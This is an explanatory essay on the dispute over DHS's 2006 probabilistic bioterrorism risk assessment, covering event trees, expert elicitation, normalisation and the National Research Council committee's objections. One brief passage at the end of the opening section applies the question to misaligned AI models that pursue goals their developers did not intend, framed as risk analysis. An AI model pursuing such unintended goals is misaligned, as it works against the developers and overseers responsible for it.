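# The dispute over probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism, and what it implies for misaligned AI

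## What is probabilistic risk assessment, and who argued about using it for terrorism?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the risk of rare, highly damaging events. Analysts list the ways something could go wrong, give each a probability and a consequence, and add up the results. Engineers developed it for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, and the chemical and aerospace industries adopted it later. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used it to assess terrorism risk, ranking 28 biological agents by the danger each posed as a weapon. The department had to assign probabilities to terrorists' decisions, such as which target to attack and which agent to use. A committee of outside experts told the department that this was the wrong way to treat a thinking opponent. The department and its advisers disagreed with the committee, and the two sides argued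 in journals until 2011.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Risk analysts mostly start from a definition that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published in 1981, in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. They defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario, and the risk is the full list of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth question, about the time horizon, because a 1% probability is of little use unless we know whether it covers a year or a century.

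Analysts often reduce the list to a single number, the expected loss, by multiplying each scenario's probability by its consequence and summing the products. But a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected loss of $10, and few people would treat them alike. So a full PRA also includes a curve that gives, for each size of loss, the probability of losing at least that much.

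The method grew out of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts had too few past reactor disasters to calculate a rate from, so they used engineers' experience of failures in pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate how often enough of these parts would fail together to cause a disaster. The main attraction of PRA is still that it lets analysts estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened, as long as the event can be broken down into smaller ones that have.

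### A two-step event tree

Analysts usually break a risk down with an event tree, a branching diagram of successive events in which every branch has a probability. For example, a hypothetical factory machine needs constant cooling. Its main pump has a 0.01 chance of failing in any year, and its backup pump has a 0.05 chance of not starting when the main pump fails. Repairs cost $100,000 if the backup covers the failure, but if both pumps fail, the machine burns out and the loss is $10 million.

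| Path through the tree | Probability per year | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump keeps running | 0.99 | $0 | $0 |
| Main pump fails, backup starts | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | $100,000 | $950 |
| Main pump fails, backup fails | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | $10 million | $5,000 |

The expected loss is $5,950 a year, and 84% of it comes from a path expected about once in 2,000 years. The factory can also use the tree to decide what to spend on safeguards. A second backup that also had a 0.05 chance of failing, independently of the first, would cut the expected loss to about $1,250, so it is worth buying if it costs less than about $4,700 a year.

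The result depends on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. The 0.05 is the conditional probability that the backup fails *given that* the main pump has failed. Suppose one in ten main-pump failures comes from a flood that disables every pump in the room. Then the worst path has a probability of at least 0.001, twice the figure in the table, and adding more backups in the same room cannot bring it below that. The National Academies list an unwarranted assumption of independence among the simplifications that can spoil a risk analysis.

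Analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in such a tree. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation. An engineer who knew for certain that the backup fails five times in a hundred still could not say whether it will start next time, and further study would not help. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. If the engineer has seen only a few dozen starts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. The expected loss then lies somewhere between $2,980 and $10,900 a year, and more testing would narrow the range. In a full PRA, the analyst replaces each branch probability with a spread of values and uses a computer to draw from those spreads many times, which produces a family of risk curves. Each curve shows the effect of chance, while wider gaps between the curves mean that the analyst knows less about the true probabilities.

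A human decision is hard to fit into this scheme, because the person making it may know it when the defender does not, and the defender's actions in the meantime may change it.

### Where the numbers come from

Analysts can use maintenance records to estimate how often pumps fail. Where records are insufficient, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from specialists. They define the quantity exactly, choose experts with a wide range of credible views, train them to answer in the required form, and warn them about overconfidence. They then combine the answers, either by leading the group towards a consensus or by taking a weighted average.

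People find it easier to compare likelihoods than to estimate absolute probabilities, so elicitors often ask for comparisons. The Battelle Memorial Institute, the Ohio research contractor that carried out the department's assessment, built a software tool that worked this way for the next round, in 2008. In an example from slides that DHS (2008) later released, an expert considers four ways a group might get hold of a biological agent, picks the most likely, and judges the others to be 25%, 50% and 75% less likely. The ratios are therefore 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and dividing each by their sum, 2.5, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expert then says how uncertain the judgement is, for instance that the true value of the first probability is as likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.6 as outside that range, and the software turns this into a spread of possible values.

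The calculation produces a definite answer whether or not the expert knows anything. The National Academies cite an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked people for ranges so wide that the truth should have fallen outside them only 2% of the time. It fell outside 41% of the time, and 23% after a round of feedback. Roger Cooke developed one remedy, which is to test experts on questions whose answers are known or soon will be, and to weight each expert by the results. Quite often, some experts get no weight. But skill at one set of questions may not carry over to another, and there have been too few bioterrorist campaigns to base a test on.

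### From reactors to terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments and insurers wanted estimates of terrorism risk but had very little data to base them on. *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, the final report of a National Academies committee, later contrasted terrorism with natural disasters in one of its chapters. Modellers of natural catastrophes had been working since the late 1980s and had historical records to draw on, while the first such models of terrorism date from 2002. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was meant for rare, terrible events with hardly any data, so it must have looked like the obvious choice.

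Analysts also had a simple formula to hand:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat here is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if attempted, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. If a building has a 2% chance of being attacked this year, an attack would have a 25% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would cost $400 million, the risk is 0.02 × 0.25 × $400 million, or $2 million a year. The formula has the same structure as the pump tree, with the attack in place of the main pump's failure and the attack's success in place of the backup's failure. Critics have faulted the formula on several grounds, but its defenders never claimed that the probability of an attack was easy to estimate. In a technical note for the department in May 2008, Barry Ezell, an Army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision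 theorist at the University of Southern California, called attack probabilities "by far the hardest to assess".

In the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), also known as Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, President George W. Bush called for "periodic assessments of the evolving biological weapons threat" and made DHS responsible for them. The results were to guide spending on biodefence and expose gaps in the country's defences. The public text gives no interval, and part of the directive is classified, but *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the duty as biennial. DHS chose PRA for the assessments in 2005. Richard Denning of Battelle told the committee in August 2006 that applying the event-tree approach for reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", but the committee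 came to think it was not straightforward at all.

### The exchange, 2006 to 2011

- January 2006: DHS completes its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (the 2006 assessment). The report on it follows in October.
- Early 2007: a committee of the National Research Council, which conducted studies for the US National Academies, reviews the method at the department's request. In the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) it finds the use of PRA mostly "consistent with well-accepted practice" in fields such as reactor safety, but asks for a better analysis of intelligent adversaries, meaning opponents who observe defences and choose actions to further their own goals.
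- September 2008: the committee's final report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), is far harsher. The committee now rejects the 2006 assessment as a basis for decisions and holds that attack probabilities should come out of an analysis and not go into it.
- By 2 October 2008: DHS posts a rebuttal on its website, on a page with the heading *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), along with the note by Ezell and von Winterfeldt.
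- December 2008: Parnell and colleagues, all five of them members of the committee, put their case in the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*.
- March 2009: Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, answer them in the same journal.
- 2010: Ezell, Steven Bennett, von Winterfeldt and two co-authors publish a longer defence of PRA in *Risk Analysis*.
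- 2011: Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, attack that defence. Ezell objects that they have only repackaged limitations which the 2010 article had already admitted, and they reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he has refuted none of their examples.

### Who was arguing

Almost everyone in this exchange had a stake in it. Bennett managed the programme that produced the 2006 assessment, so the 2010 article was in part a defence of his own work. Von Winterfeldt had sat on the panel that reviewed the assessment in 2005. He also directed the Center for Risk and Economic Analysis of Terrorism Events, a homeland security research centre whose representatives attended the committee's first meeting. DHS commissioned the note that he and Ezell wrote, while it was preparing its reply to the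 committee.

The critics also had a stake in the dispute. Gregory Parnell, a professor at the US Military Academy, chaired the committee, and the contents list of the National Research Council's (2008) final report gives him as sole author of an appendix on bioterrorism risk analysis with decision trees. The appendix described Parnell's own model, which the committee proposed as a replacement for the department's. DHS (2008) remarked in its rebuttal that Parnell had spent the past year presenting the model at national conferences as the best solution to the problem. Gerald Brown, a committee member from the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote another appendix with two colleagues there. It proposed a different replacement, a method for choosing the best set of defences against an attacker who can see them. Anthony Cox, a private consultant, was also on the committee. When Brown and Cox criticised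 the department's defenders in 2011, they were continuing an argument they had joined in 2006.

None of this makes either side wrong. Few people knew both risk analysis and bioterrorism well enough to join in, and most of those who did had a method to defend. But it is a reason to put more weight on the worked examples than on the appeals to authority, which both sides made. Authority did not divide neatly in any case. Garrick, who had helped to write the 1981 definition of risk, oversaw the independent review of the committee's report for the National Research Council. He was also one of seven experts whom Ezell and von Winterfeldt polled for DHS, and one of the five who agreed with them that PRA and event trees are useful in analysing terrorism risk. (The overseer of a review checks that the committee has dealt with its reviewers' comments, and need not share its conclusions.)

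Both sides also agreed that terrorists adapt. Ezell and von Winterfeldt wrote in their note that terrorists, unlike nature or machines, are intelligent adversaries who may adjust to whatever the defender does. They thought experts could allow for this when estimating probabilities, and could revise the estimates as defences changed. The committee thought the model itself had to represent this adaptation.

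The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, and anyone estimating the risk from such a model has to decide whether to put a probability on what it will choose to do.

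## How did the 2006 bioterrorism assessment represent an attacker's choices?

For the 2006 assessment, DHS and Battelle assigned a probability to every choice a bioterrorist would have to make. They divided an attack into 17 stages, from a group's decision to attempt one to whether anyone detects it, and joined the stages into an event tree. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the third chapter of the National Academies' 2008 report, describes the tree and gives the number of paths through it. The table below condenses that count by merging five stages that concern making the agent.

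| Stage | What it settles | Whose action | Outcomes | Paths so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kind of group, and how often it tries | Attacker | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Kind of target | Attacker | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | Biological agent | Attacker | 28 | 896 |
| 4 | Means of release | Attacker | 9 | 8,064 |
| 5 | Source of the agent | Attacker | 4 | 32,256 |
| 6 | Stopped while acquiring it? | Defender | 2 | 64,512 |
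| 7–11 | Where and how the group makes it | Attacker | 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 | 6,967,296 |
| 12 | Stopped during production? | Defender | 2 | 13,934,592 |
| 13 | Transport and storage | Attacker | 3 | 41,803,776 |
| 14 | Stopped in transit? | Defender | 2 | 83,607,552 |
| 15 | Stopped during the attack? | Defender | 2 | 167,215,104 |
| 16 | One attack or several | Attacker | 2 | 334,430,208 |
| 17 | How anyone detects the attack, if at all | Defender | 3 | 1,003,290,624 |

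Twelve of the 17 stages are the attacker's choices. The other five are points where the authorities may stop or detect the attack, though the first also covers an attacker who fails to get the agent. Most of the tree's size comes from the attacker's choices, which can combine in nearly 21 million ways. The other five stages multiply that by 48.

Ezell, Bennett and their co-authors gave different totals, 16 events and 74 branches, in their 2010 article. The outcomes in the committee's table add up to 82, and Battelle's slides list the same 17 events and 82 branches. Leaving out target selection, which is one event with eight branches, would account for the whole difference, but they may have counted in some other way.

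### Thousands of probabilities, millions of paths

Battelle calculated the tree separately for each of the 28 agents. One agent's share of the billion paths is about 35.8 million, which agrees with the "more than 35 million scenarios" that Battelle reported for anthrax in the slides DHS released. The committee gives a maximum of 350 million for one agent, about ten times as many, apparently because it added an 18th stage that sorts the deaths from an attack into ten ranges.

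The committee counted as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities for all the paths for one agent. The number is so much smaller because the probability of an event depended on only a few of the events before it. For example, the chance that the authorities would intercept the agent in transit depended only on whether the group had made it in the United States or abroad. One production stage depended on five earlier events and needed up to 2,592 probabilities for each agent.

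Many of the paths ended early or had no chance of happening. For anthrax, Battelle counted 870,000 paths that contributed to the result and on which nobody stopped the attacker. The committee, citing the 2006 report, gives 192,928 scenarios for the largest tree for any agent and 1,184 for one of the others. Its largest figure is lower than Battelle's count for anthrax, perhaps because the two counted different things. Either way, there were too many scenarios to check one by one, so the results depended on the few thousand probabilities.

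### How a choice became a split fraction

Battelle called the probability of taking a branch its split fraction. At the second stage, the attacker picks one of eight kinds of target, such as a large open building, the food supply or a person who receives a letter. Each of the four kinds of group (international terrorists, state-sponsored groups, domestic organisations, and individuals or small cells) had its own eight fractions, which had to add up to 1. Battelle derived them by comparing targets in pairs on what an attack would cost, how much harm it could do, and whether the target had political or religious meaning. The figures are blank in the slides.

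The first stage worked differently because it had to represent how often attacks would begin. Battelle used international historical data and advice from intelligence agencies to estimate how many attempts each kind of group would begin per year. For example, if international groups began 0.03 attempts a year and all groups together began 0.1, 30% of attempts would follow the international branch.

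For the choice of agent, Battelle combined two judgements. Intelligence analysts made what the slides call a "coarse ranking" of the agents' relative probabilities, based mainly on "familiarity". Battelle then scored each agent on its lethality, its stability and how easy it was to acquire, and multiplied the two:

selection probability = (analysts' figure)^0.6 × (agent's score)^0.4

The exponents give the analysts' scores somewhat more weight. If the analysts put one agent at 0.2 and another at 0.05, and Battelle's scores are the reverse, the formula gives 0.115 for the first and 0.087 for the second. The agent the analysts favoured is then about a third more likely. Battelle then had to rescale the results so that the 28 agents' probabilities added up to 1.

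That still left many fractions to fill in. Four kinds of group and eight kinds of target make 32 situations in which an attacker might choose among 28 agents, or 896 branches in all. Washburn (2008), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, an outside review that the committee printed with its report, explains that Battelle used one figure for each agent in all 32 situations, except where it had ruled out a combination of agent and target as inconceivable. (BTRA is the department's abbreviation for the assessment, and Alan Washburn was an emeritus professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown also worked.) So if the figures made one agent twice as likely as another, it was twice as likely for a state-sponsored group and for a lone individual, and for every target on which both agents were possible.

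Washburn pointed out that the shortcut could change the experts' estimates. Suppose that attackers choose two targets equally often, and an expert thinks that two agents are equally likely. If the second agent is useless against the second target, the shortcut assigns the first agent all of the attacks on that target and half of the rest, so its overall probability is 0.75 instead of the expert's 0.5. Washburn also objected to asking experts for an "input regarding known preferences of terrorists". One expert might take this to mean the probability that terrorists would choose the agent, and another might take it to mean something else. If an expert had already allowed for lethality, Battelle's formula would count it again.

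It is not entirely clear who the experts were. The committee concluded from the documentation that most of them came from Battelle, but DHS, in a February 2007 presentation, credited the intelligence inputs to "a panel of 12 senior intel analysts". Both could be true, since many of the fractions concerned technical matters such as storage rather than what terrorists wanted.

### Five hundred versions of each tree

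To allow for the experts' uncertainty, Battelle represented each fraction with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that can be narrow or wide. The fractions at one event have to add up to 1, so Battelle turned each choice into a series of two-way questions.

For example, an attacker might have four options with average probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first question is whether the attacker picks the first option, which has an average probability of 0.4. If not, the average chance of the second option is 0.3 out of the remaining 0.6, or 0.5. If the attacker rejects that too, the average chance of the third is 0.2 out of 0.3, or about 0.67, and the fourth option gets whatever is left. Each question has its own beta distribution. If the computer draws 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 from these distributions, the four options get probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.21 and 0.09, which add up to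 1. Battelle had first tried asking the experts these two-way questions directly, but they found them hard to answer.

DHS defended its use of probability distributions by arguing that single values would grossly overstate its confidence, and said that the experts' distributions were typically quite wide. But in reply to Washburn, the department's team explained that experts had rarely supplied enough information to set a width. Where they had not, Battelle made the distribution as wide as it could while keeping a single peak. This was cautious, but it means that the width of the final bands depended a good deal on Battelle's rule and does not simply measure how unsure the analysts were.

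Battelle then drew 500 values from every spread, of which there were more than 3,000. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each spread into 500 slices of equal probability and draws once from each, so that even a modest number of draws covers the whole range. Each set of draws, one from every spread, produced a complete tree for the agent, from which the computer calculated the expected number of deaths. The committee reports that a typical path might have a probability of about one in ten billion, even given the choice of agent, and cause tens of thousands of deaths. Such a path with 20,000 deaths adds only 0.000002 to the agent's expected deaths, which are the sum over a great many paths.

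Fixing the agent in advance can change the probability of each target, because the attacker in the tree chooses the target first. Suppose attackers choose two targets equally often, and pick a certain agent 10% of the time for the first target and 30% for the second. Once we know they have picked this agent, the chance that they are attacking the second target is 75%, not 50%. Washburn could not tell from the documentation whether or how Battelle had made this adjustment.

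### From the trees to a ranking

The 500 trees gave 500 estimates of the expected deaths from each agent. DHS reported their average and their 5th and 95th percentiles, weighted by the probability that attackers would choose the agent. The main product was a chart that ranked the 28 agents by average risk, with a dot for each agent's average and a bar for its range. DHS also divided every figure by the total for all agents, so the chart showed relative risk instead of deaths. The committee objected strongly to this.

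Because of this weighting, the analysts' view of terrorists' preferences could decide an agent's rank. Suppose an attempt with one agent would cause 1,000 expected deaths and attackers choose it 2% of the time, while an attempt with another would cause 50 and they choose it half the time. The second ranks higher, with 25 expected deaths per attempt against 20. If the analysts had given the first agent a 3% chance of being chosen, it would have had 30 and ranked above the second. According to the committee, the three agents the experts thought most likely had about 80% of the selection probability, and the other 25 shared the rest. An agent could therefore rank low because it was not very dangerous or because the experts doubted anyone would choose it, and the chart did not show which. The committee recommended printing the selection probabilities beside the results.

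The bars are also easy to misread because they show only epistemic uncertainty and leave out chance variation. As Washburn noted, if the experts had been certain of every fraction, each bar would have shrunk to a point, even for an infectious agent that might kill a handful of people or a very large number. DHS used the bars to judge which agents differed enough in risk to belong in separate tiers. They are some help with that, but they do not show how bad an attack could be.

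### Where the attacker's intelligence came in

The tree did not represent an attacker weighing options. DHS maintained that the analysts had already taken this reasoning into account. According to DHS, Bennett told the committee in February 2007 that analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and decision processes, and considered the possible consequences of an attack, before giving their probabilities. They also had some information about what terrorists had done. DHS says that Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, defended this approach at the meeting and thought it entirely possible for an analyst to account for an adversary's intelligence in a single probability.

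The committee accepts in its chapter that this could make sense in principle, but only if the experts had analysed the entire decision process, and it "saw no evidence" that they had. The slides partly support DHS on targets, because the comparisons took account of cost, harm and symbolism. They support it less on agents, because the analysts ranked these coarsely by familiarity, and a formula added lethality and ease of acquisition afterwards. Battelle also kept poor choices in the tree, with a high probability of failure, so it was not assuming that attackers always choose well.

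The analysts set the probabilities of terrorists' choices once, for conditions expected between January 2006 and December 2010. The committee gives the example of a discovery that completely changes the estimated effects of an agent. The deaths at the ends of the tree's paths would change, but the probability that terrorists choose the agent would stay the same until somebody revised it. Battelle did include one reaction by the defender. It assumed that the authorities would be more alert after a successful attack, so it multiplied the attacker's chance of getting past each of three later checks by 0.9, which cut the chance of getting past all three to about 0.73 of its previous value. The tree had no similar rule for attackers who notice a new defence and switch to another agent or target.

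### The second analysis

Alongside the tree, DHS ran a simpler multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option against several criteria and combines the scores. The analysis took up 58 pages of the 2006 report, and DHS said it confirmed 75% to 80% of the tree's prioritisation results. DHS complained that the committee, which wanted more decision analysis, had given this work three sentences.

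The agreement is some evidence that the ranking did not depend entirely on the tree's complicated structure. But a fifth to a quarter of the results did not match, and DHS did not say in that passage whether the percentage counted agents ranked in the same position or only in the same tier. The two methods may also have agreed because they used the same judgements about the same agents. If so, a mistake about what terrorists prefer would affect both.

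## What did the committee find wrong, and how did the department answer?

The National Research Council committee objected mainly to DHS's use of probabilities of terrorists' choices as inputs to its model. The committee wrote in the summary of its final report that the probability of an adversary's choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It made 13 recommendations, the last of which was that DHS not base decisions on the 2006 assessment until it had corrected the deficiencies.

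DHS (2008) replied that the committee had misunderstood much of the assessment, and that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real. Outsiders can check only part of this because the government classified the 2006 report as secret and released only portions of it. The public record consists mainly of the committee's description, the rebuttal, and the slides and emails that DHS published with the rebuttal. DHS was also responding to a draft it had received in January 2008 for a security review, and the committee changed some of the wording before publication.

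### An output, not an input

The committee wrote that the assessment's probabilities were based on past events, while terrorists look ahead and keep adjusting their tactics to exploit any weakness. Suppose experts think attackers are equally likely to use either of two agents, each of which would kill 1,000 people, and the government then buys a vaccine that cuts deaths from the first to 100. With fixed probabilities, expected deaths per attack fall from 1,000 to 550. But if attackers know about the vaccine and all switch to the second agent, expected deaths stay at 1,000.

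In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the seventh chapter of the National Research Council's final report, the committee added that the assessed probability of a terrorist's decision was "independent of the potential consequences of the attack". DHS called this incorrect, and DHS seems to be right about the literal wording, since Battelle took harm into account for both targets and agents. But nothing linked those judgements to the models that calculated deaths.

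The finding is narrower than the committee's best-known phrase suggests. The committee objected to the "exclusive use" of experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions in problems this complex. It still wanted data on threats, resources and technology as inputs, and it did not rule out expert judgement of terrorists' decisions, though it called this "a daunting task". In its third chapter, it wrote that its recommendation did not require predicting what terrorists would do. It said DHS should instead calculate the risk from hypothetical attacks against defences designed to stop them, which would give a conservative estimate.

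The argument has a gap, because an analysis of the attacker's best option does not give the probability that a real group will take it. DHS made a related point when it objected that the committee's alternative models amounted to planning for the worst case. The models assumed a terrorist who knew which choices would do the most harm, which even the US government could not always predict.

Parnell and colleagues used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to support the committee's case. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and aeroplanes as its weapon, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This is a weak argument, because an event tree adds up the risks from all its paths. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening, would kill 3,000 people, and could happen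 in 1,000 equally likely ways, each way contributes 0.3 expected deaths, for a total of 300. The total would have been low only if experts had thought any such attack unlikely.

### The one admitted error

At the 16th stage of the tree, a group that has succeeded once can attack again until the authorities stop it. If each further attack has a chance *p* of succeeding, the expected number of attacks is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). The 2006 report gave 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)² instead. During a visit to Battelle in October 2006, members of the committee pointed out that this formula gives only 1.25 attacks when *p* is 1, although a group that nobody can stop should go on attacking forever. A Battelle briefing in March 2007 gave 1 + *p*/(1 − *p*)², which is also wrong. DHS explained that the first formula was a typographical error and had not been used in the calculations, but admitted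 that the second had been.

The table gives the expected number of attacks under each formula. The first two values of *p* are the averages that DHS reported for agents made abroad and in the United States, and the third is the committee's example.

| Chance that each further attack succeeds | Formula printed in the 2006 report | Formula used in the calculations | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
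| 0.56 (made abroad) | 1.23 | 3.89 | 2.27 |
| 0.64 (made in the US) | 1.24 | 5.94 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 (committee's example) | 1.25 | 91 | 10 |

In the National Academies' chapter on the 2006 method, the committee used the 0.9 example to argue that the errors had "major influence" on the results. At the actual values, the formula overstated the number of attacks by a factor of 1.71 or 2.14, so the correct risk was about half the calculated risk. DHS sent the committee these figures in May 2007. More than a year later, the committee printed the 0.9 example anyway. It noted that it had chosen the value for illustration and did not claim that it occurred in any scenario.

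DHS also said that the error did not affect the published results, because it inflated every agent's risk by the same factor, which cancels when each risk is divided by the total. That is nearly right, but by the department's figures the inflation was 25% greater for agents made domestically than for those made abroad, so it would not cancel exactly if groups tended to make some agents in the United States and others abroad. In the tree, though, the place of production depended on the kind of group and not directly on the agent, so any distortion of the ranking was probably small. But the defence relies on normalisation, which the committee wanted DHS to give up. In a table of actual deaths, the same error would have roughly doubled the figures for repeated attacks.

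The committee and Washburn also objected to how the model combined deaths from several attacks. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a campaign of three attacks, each killing 1,000 people. DHS treated further attacks as extra occurrences of the first, which gives an average of 0.3 attacks with 1,000 deaths each. The expected loss is 300 deaths either way, but the DHS version leaves out the one-in-ten chance of losing 3,000 people in one campaign. DHS replied that it had deliberately described the consequences of single attacks, which is a legitimate choice if readers of the risk curves know about it. The committee wanted this stage of the model removed because it thought every probability in the tree would change after a first attack.

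### Ranges or single numbers

DHS took the draft to mean that Battelle had drawn the probabilities at each branching separately, so that they did not add up to 1. It replied that Battelle had not done this, because its series of two-way questions always makes the total 1. Washburn had already told the committee that the procedure always gave a total of 1 and the right averages. In the final text, the committee acknowledges that Battelle set the last probability to bring the total to 1, but still objects that the probabilities "should have a joint distribution" that makes them add up to 1. They already had such a distribution, so DHS has the stronger argument on this point.

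Washburn's remaining objection was that only the draws for the first option at each branching reproduced the spreads the experts had given. DHS answered that the experts had never given full spreads, only averages and sometimes a 5th and 95th percentile. Any distortion would have affected the width of the ranges, not the averages. The dispute about Latin hypercube sampling was even smaller. DHS cited the statistical literature to show that this method was unbiased, but conceded that it had not checked whether 500 draws were enough to make it more precise than ordinary random sampling.

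The committee's larger point was that Battelle did not need ranges. If each uncertain probability appears only once on any path, and experts' uncertainty about each one is independent of their uncertainty about the others, the averages are enough to calculate the exact distribution of deaths. For example, if the chance of stopping an attack is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the attack gets through with probability 0.6 overall, just as it would if the experts had said 0.4. The committee therefore recommended asking for single probabilities, which would be easier to collect, calculate with and explain.

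DHS accepted the mathematics, but said that the tree took only minutes to solve and that without the ranges officials would have accepted a strict ranking of the agents. It also rejected the committee's claim that nobody had used the family of risk curves. The first figure in the results chapter showed such a family, and an 83-page appendix relied on these curves.

Whether single numbers are enough depends on the purpose. An official comparing expected deaths needs only averages, but one deciding where to fund research also needs to know how uncertain each estimate is. DHS's case for keeping the distributions is weaker than it looks, because a Battelle rule had set most of their widths. But the committee's proposal to use single numbers gives the wrong average at the stage for repeated attacks, where the same chances of interception apply each time. Suppose *p*, the chance that one attack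 is followed by another, is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The average number of attacks is then 3.3, but using the average *p* of 0.6 gives 2.5. Single numbers would have been enough only if DHS had also removed repeated attacks from the model, as the committee recommended.

### Risks that add up to 1

The committee had a stronger case against normalisation, the step that turned each agent's risk into a share of the total. If the expected deaths from three agents were 600, 300 and 100, the chart would show 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The committee imagined cheap detectors and better quarantine that cut the deaths from every agent to a third, and pointed out that none of the normalised figures would change. If a vaccine instead halved the deaths from the first agent alone, the shares would become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, and the other two agents would appear to have become more dangerous.

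DHS answered that it had explained the method both in the 2006 report and at the committee's first meeting, and that its customers wanted relative risk. James Petro, who received the assessments for the White House Homeland Security Council, had told the committee that relative priorities were useful to the council's staff. DHS added that removing the normalisation was a "push of a button" change, which is a good reason not to discard the whole analysis. But the committee also complained that DHS had not printed the total it divided by, and the explanation DHS quotes from the 2006 report does not include that number. Secrecy was no reason to leave it out, since the government had classified the normalised results too.

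DHS published emails as evidence that the committee had contradicted itself. Battelle had been dividing each agent's deaths in a draw by the *average* total, so if the average total was 1,000 deaths and one agent caused 1,500 in a draw, its share came out at 1.5. After the first meeting, Nancy McMillan of Battelle proposed dividing by the total within each draw instead, so that no share could exceed 1, and Pollock agreed. DHS used this method in 2008, and could not understand why the committee then rejected relative figures altogether. But Pollock had left open in his email whether it was advisable to look at relative contributions at all ("that's another issue"). The committee had also criticised normalisation in a footnote to its interim report, saying that it loses the actual size of the risk and makes most spending decisions hard to analyse.

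### The epidemic model

The committee judged that SEIR, a model of how disease spreads, was too detailed for the available evidence. The model divides a population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered people, and calculates how many move from one group to the next over time. It needs a rate for each of these moves, and the committee wrote that doctors have seen too few cases of many of these diseases to provide the rates.

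DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. In February 2007 the department had shown the committee 31 slides on possible changes for 2008, including SEIR modelling for every agent. The 2006 assessment had used SEIR only for the six contagious agents. For the other 22, including anthrax, it had used a different model, which DHS said the committee never mentioned. DHS also printed passages from the draft beside very similar ones from an email by Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had heard most of the February briefing but had not reviewed the 2006 report.

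DHS seems to be right about the 2006 assessment. Yet two months after it posted this reply, Parnell and colleagues claimed in print that the data could not support the SEIR models for any agent on the list, "not even" anthrax. The objection is stronger against the plans for 2008, which the committee also advised against using. DHS pointed out that its 2006 inputs on infectious diseases came from more than 2,800 articles, and that government health experts had checked them. But the number of articles does not show that any of them measured what a more detailed model would need.

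### From the draft to the final report

The committee softened some of its language between its January 2008 draft and its final text that September. It wrote in the draft that the 2006 assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", and in the final text that the assessment "does not properly model" them. The new wording is much easier to defend, because DHS could rebut the old wording by pointing out that its analysts had discussed terrorists' aims, but this would not show that they had modeled terrorists properly. The committee also became more cautious about Parnell's decision model, saying in the draft that the model "resolves" all the major deficiencies of the 2006 assessment and in the final text that it "has the potential to resolve" them.

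The committee had also called PRA, as DHS used it, "the wrong framework" for risks that depend on an intelligent adversary's choices. In the final version of chapter 7, it objected to using event trees "alone" and recommended exploring other models "in addition to using event trees". DHS does not quote this passage, so the draft may already have included the recommendation. Either way, DHS's complaint that the committee wanted to exclude PRA does not fit the published text. The committee was not entirely consistent. It recommended that DHS use elicitation techniques to assess terrorists' decisions, but a few pages later wrote that the model would be much simpler without eliciting probabilities for those decisions.

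Other changes did not favour DHS. In the draft, the committee based its verdict on four recommendations, on intelligent adversaries, normalisation, the epidemic model, and losses other than deaths and illness. DHS organised its rebuttal around those four. In the final text, the committee cites all its recommendations and the reasons for them. It also kept its statement that mathematical and statistical mistakes had "corrupted results", a stronger claim than the public record supports. DHS had promised to update its review when the final report came out, but the version it posted still quotes the draft. On the same web page, DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left it to decide which ones qualified.

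### "Adequate but incomplete"

DHS also asked why the committee had changed its verdict. In the National Research Council's interim report, the committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had written this after two days of briefings, before it received the full 2006 report. DHS produced security records showing that it had sent copies to Parnell, Brown and the National Academies on 16 October 2006, which it said was at least three months before the interim report appeared. But DHS was counting from the 2007 edition, and the committee had already issued the interim report electronically in November 2006. Parnell and Brown therefore had their copies for two to seven weeks before it came out, probably while colleagues were already finishing or reviewing the text.

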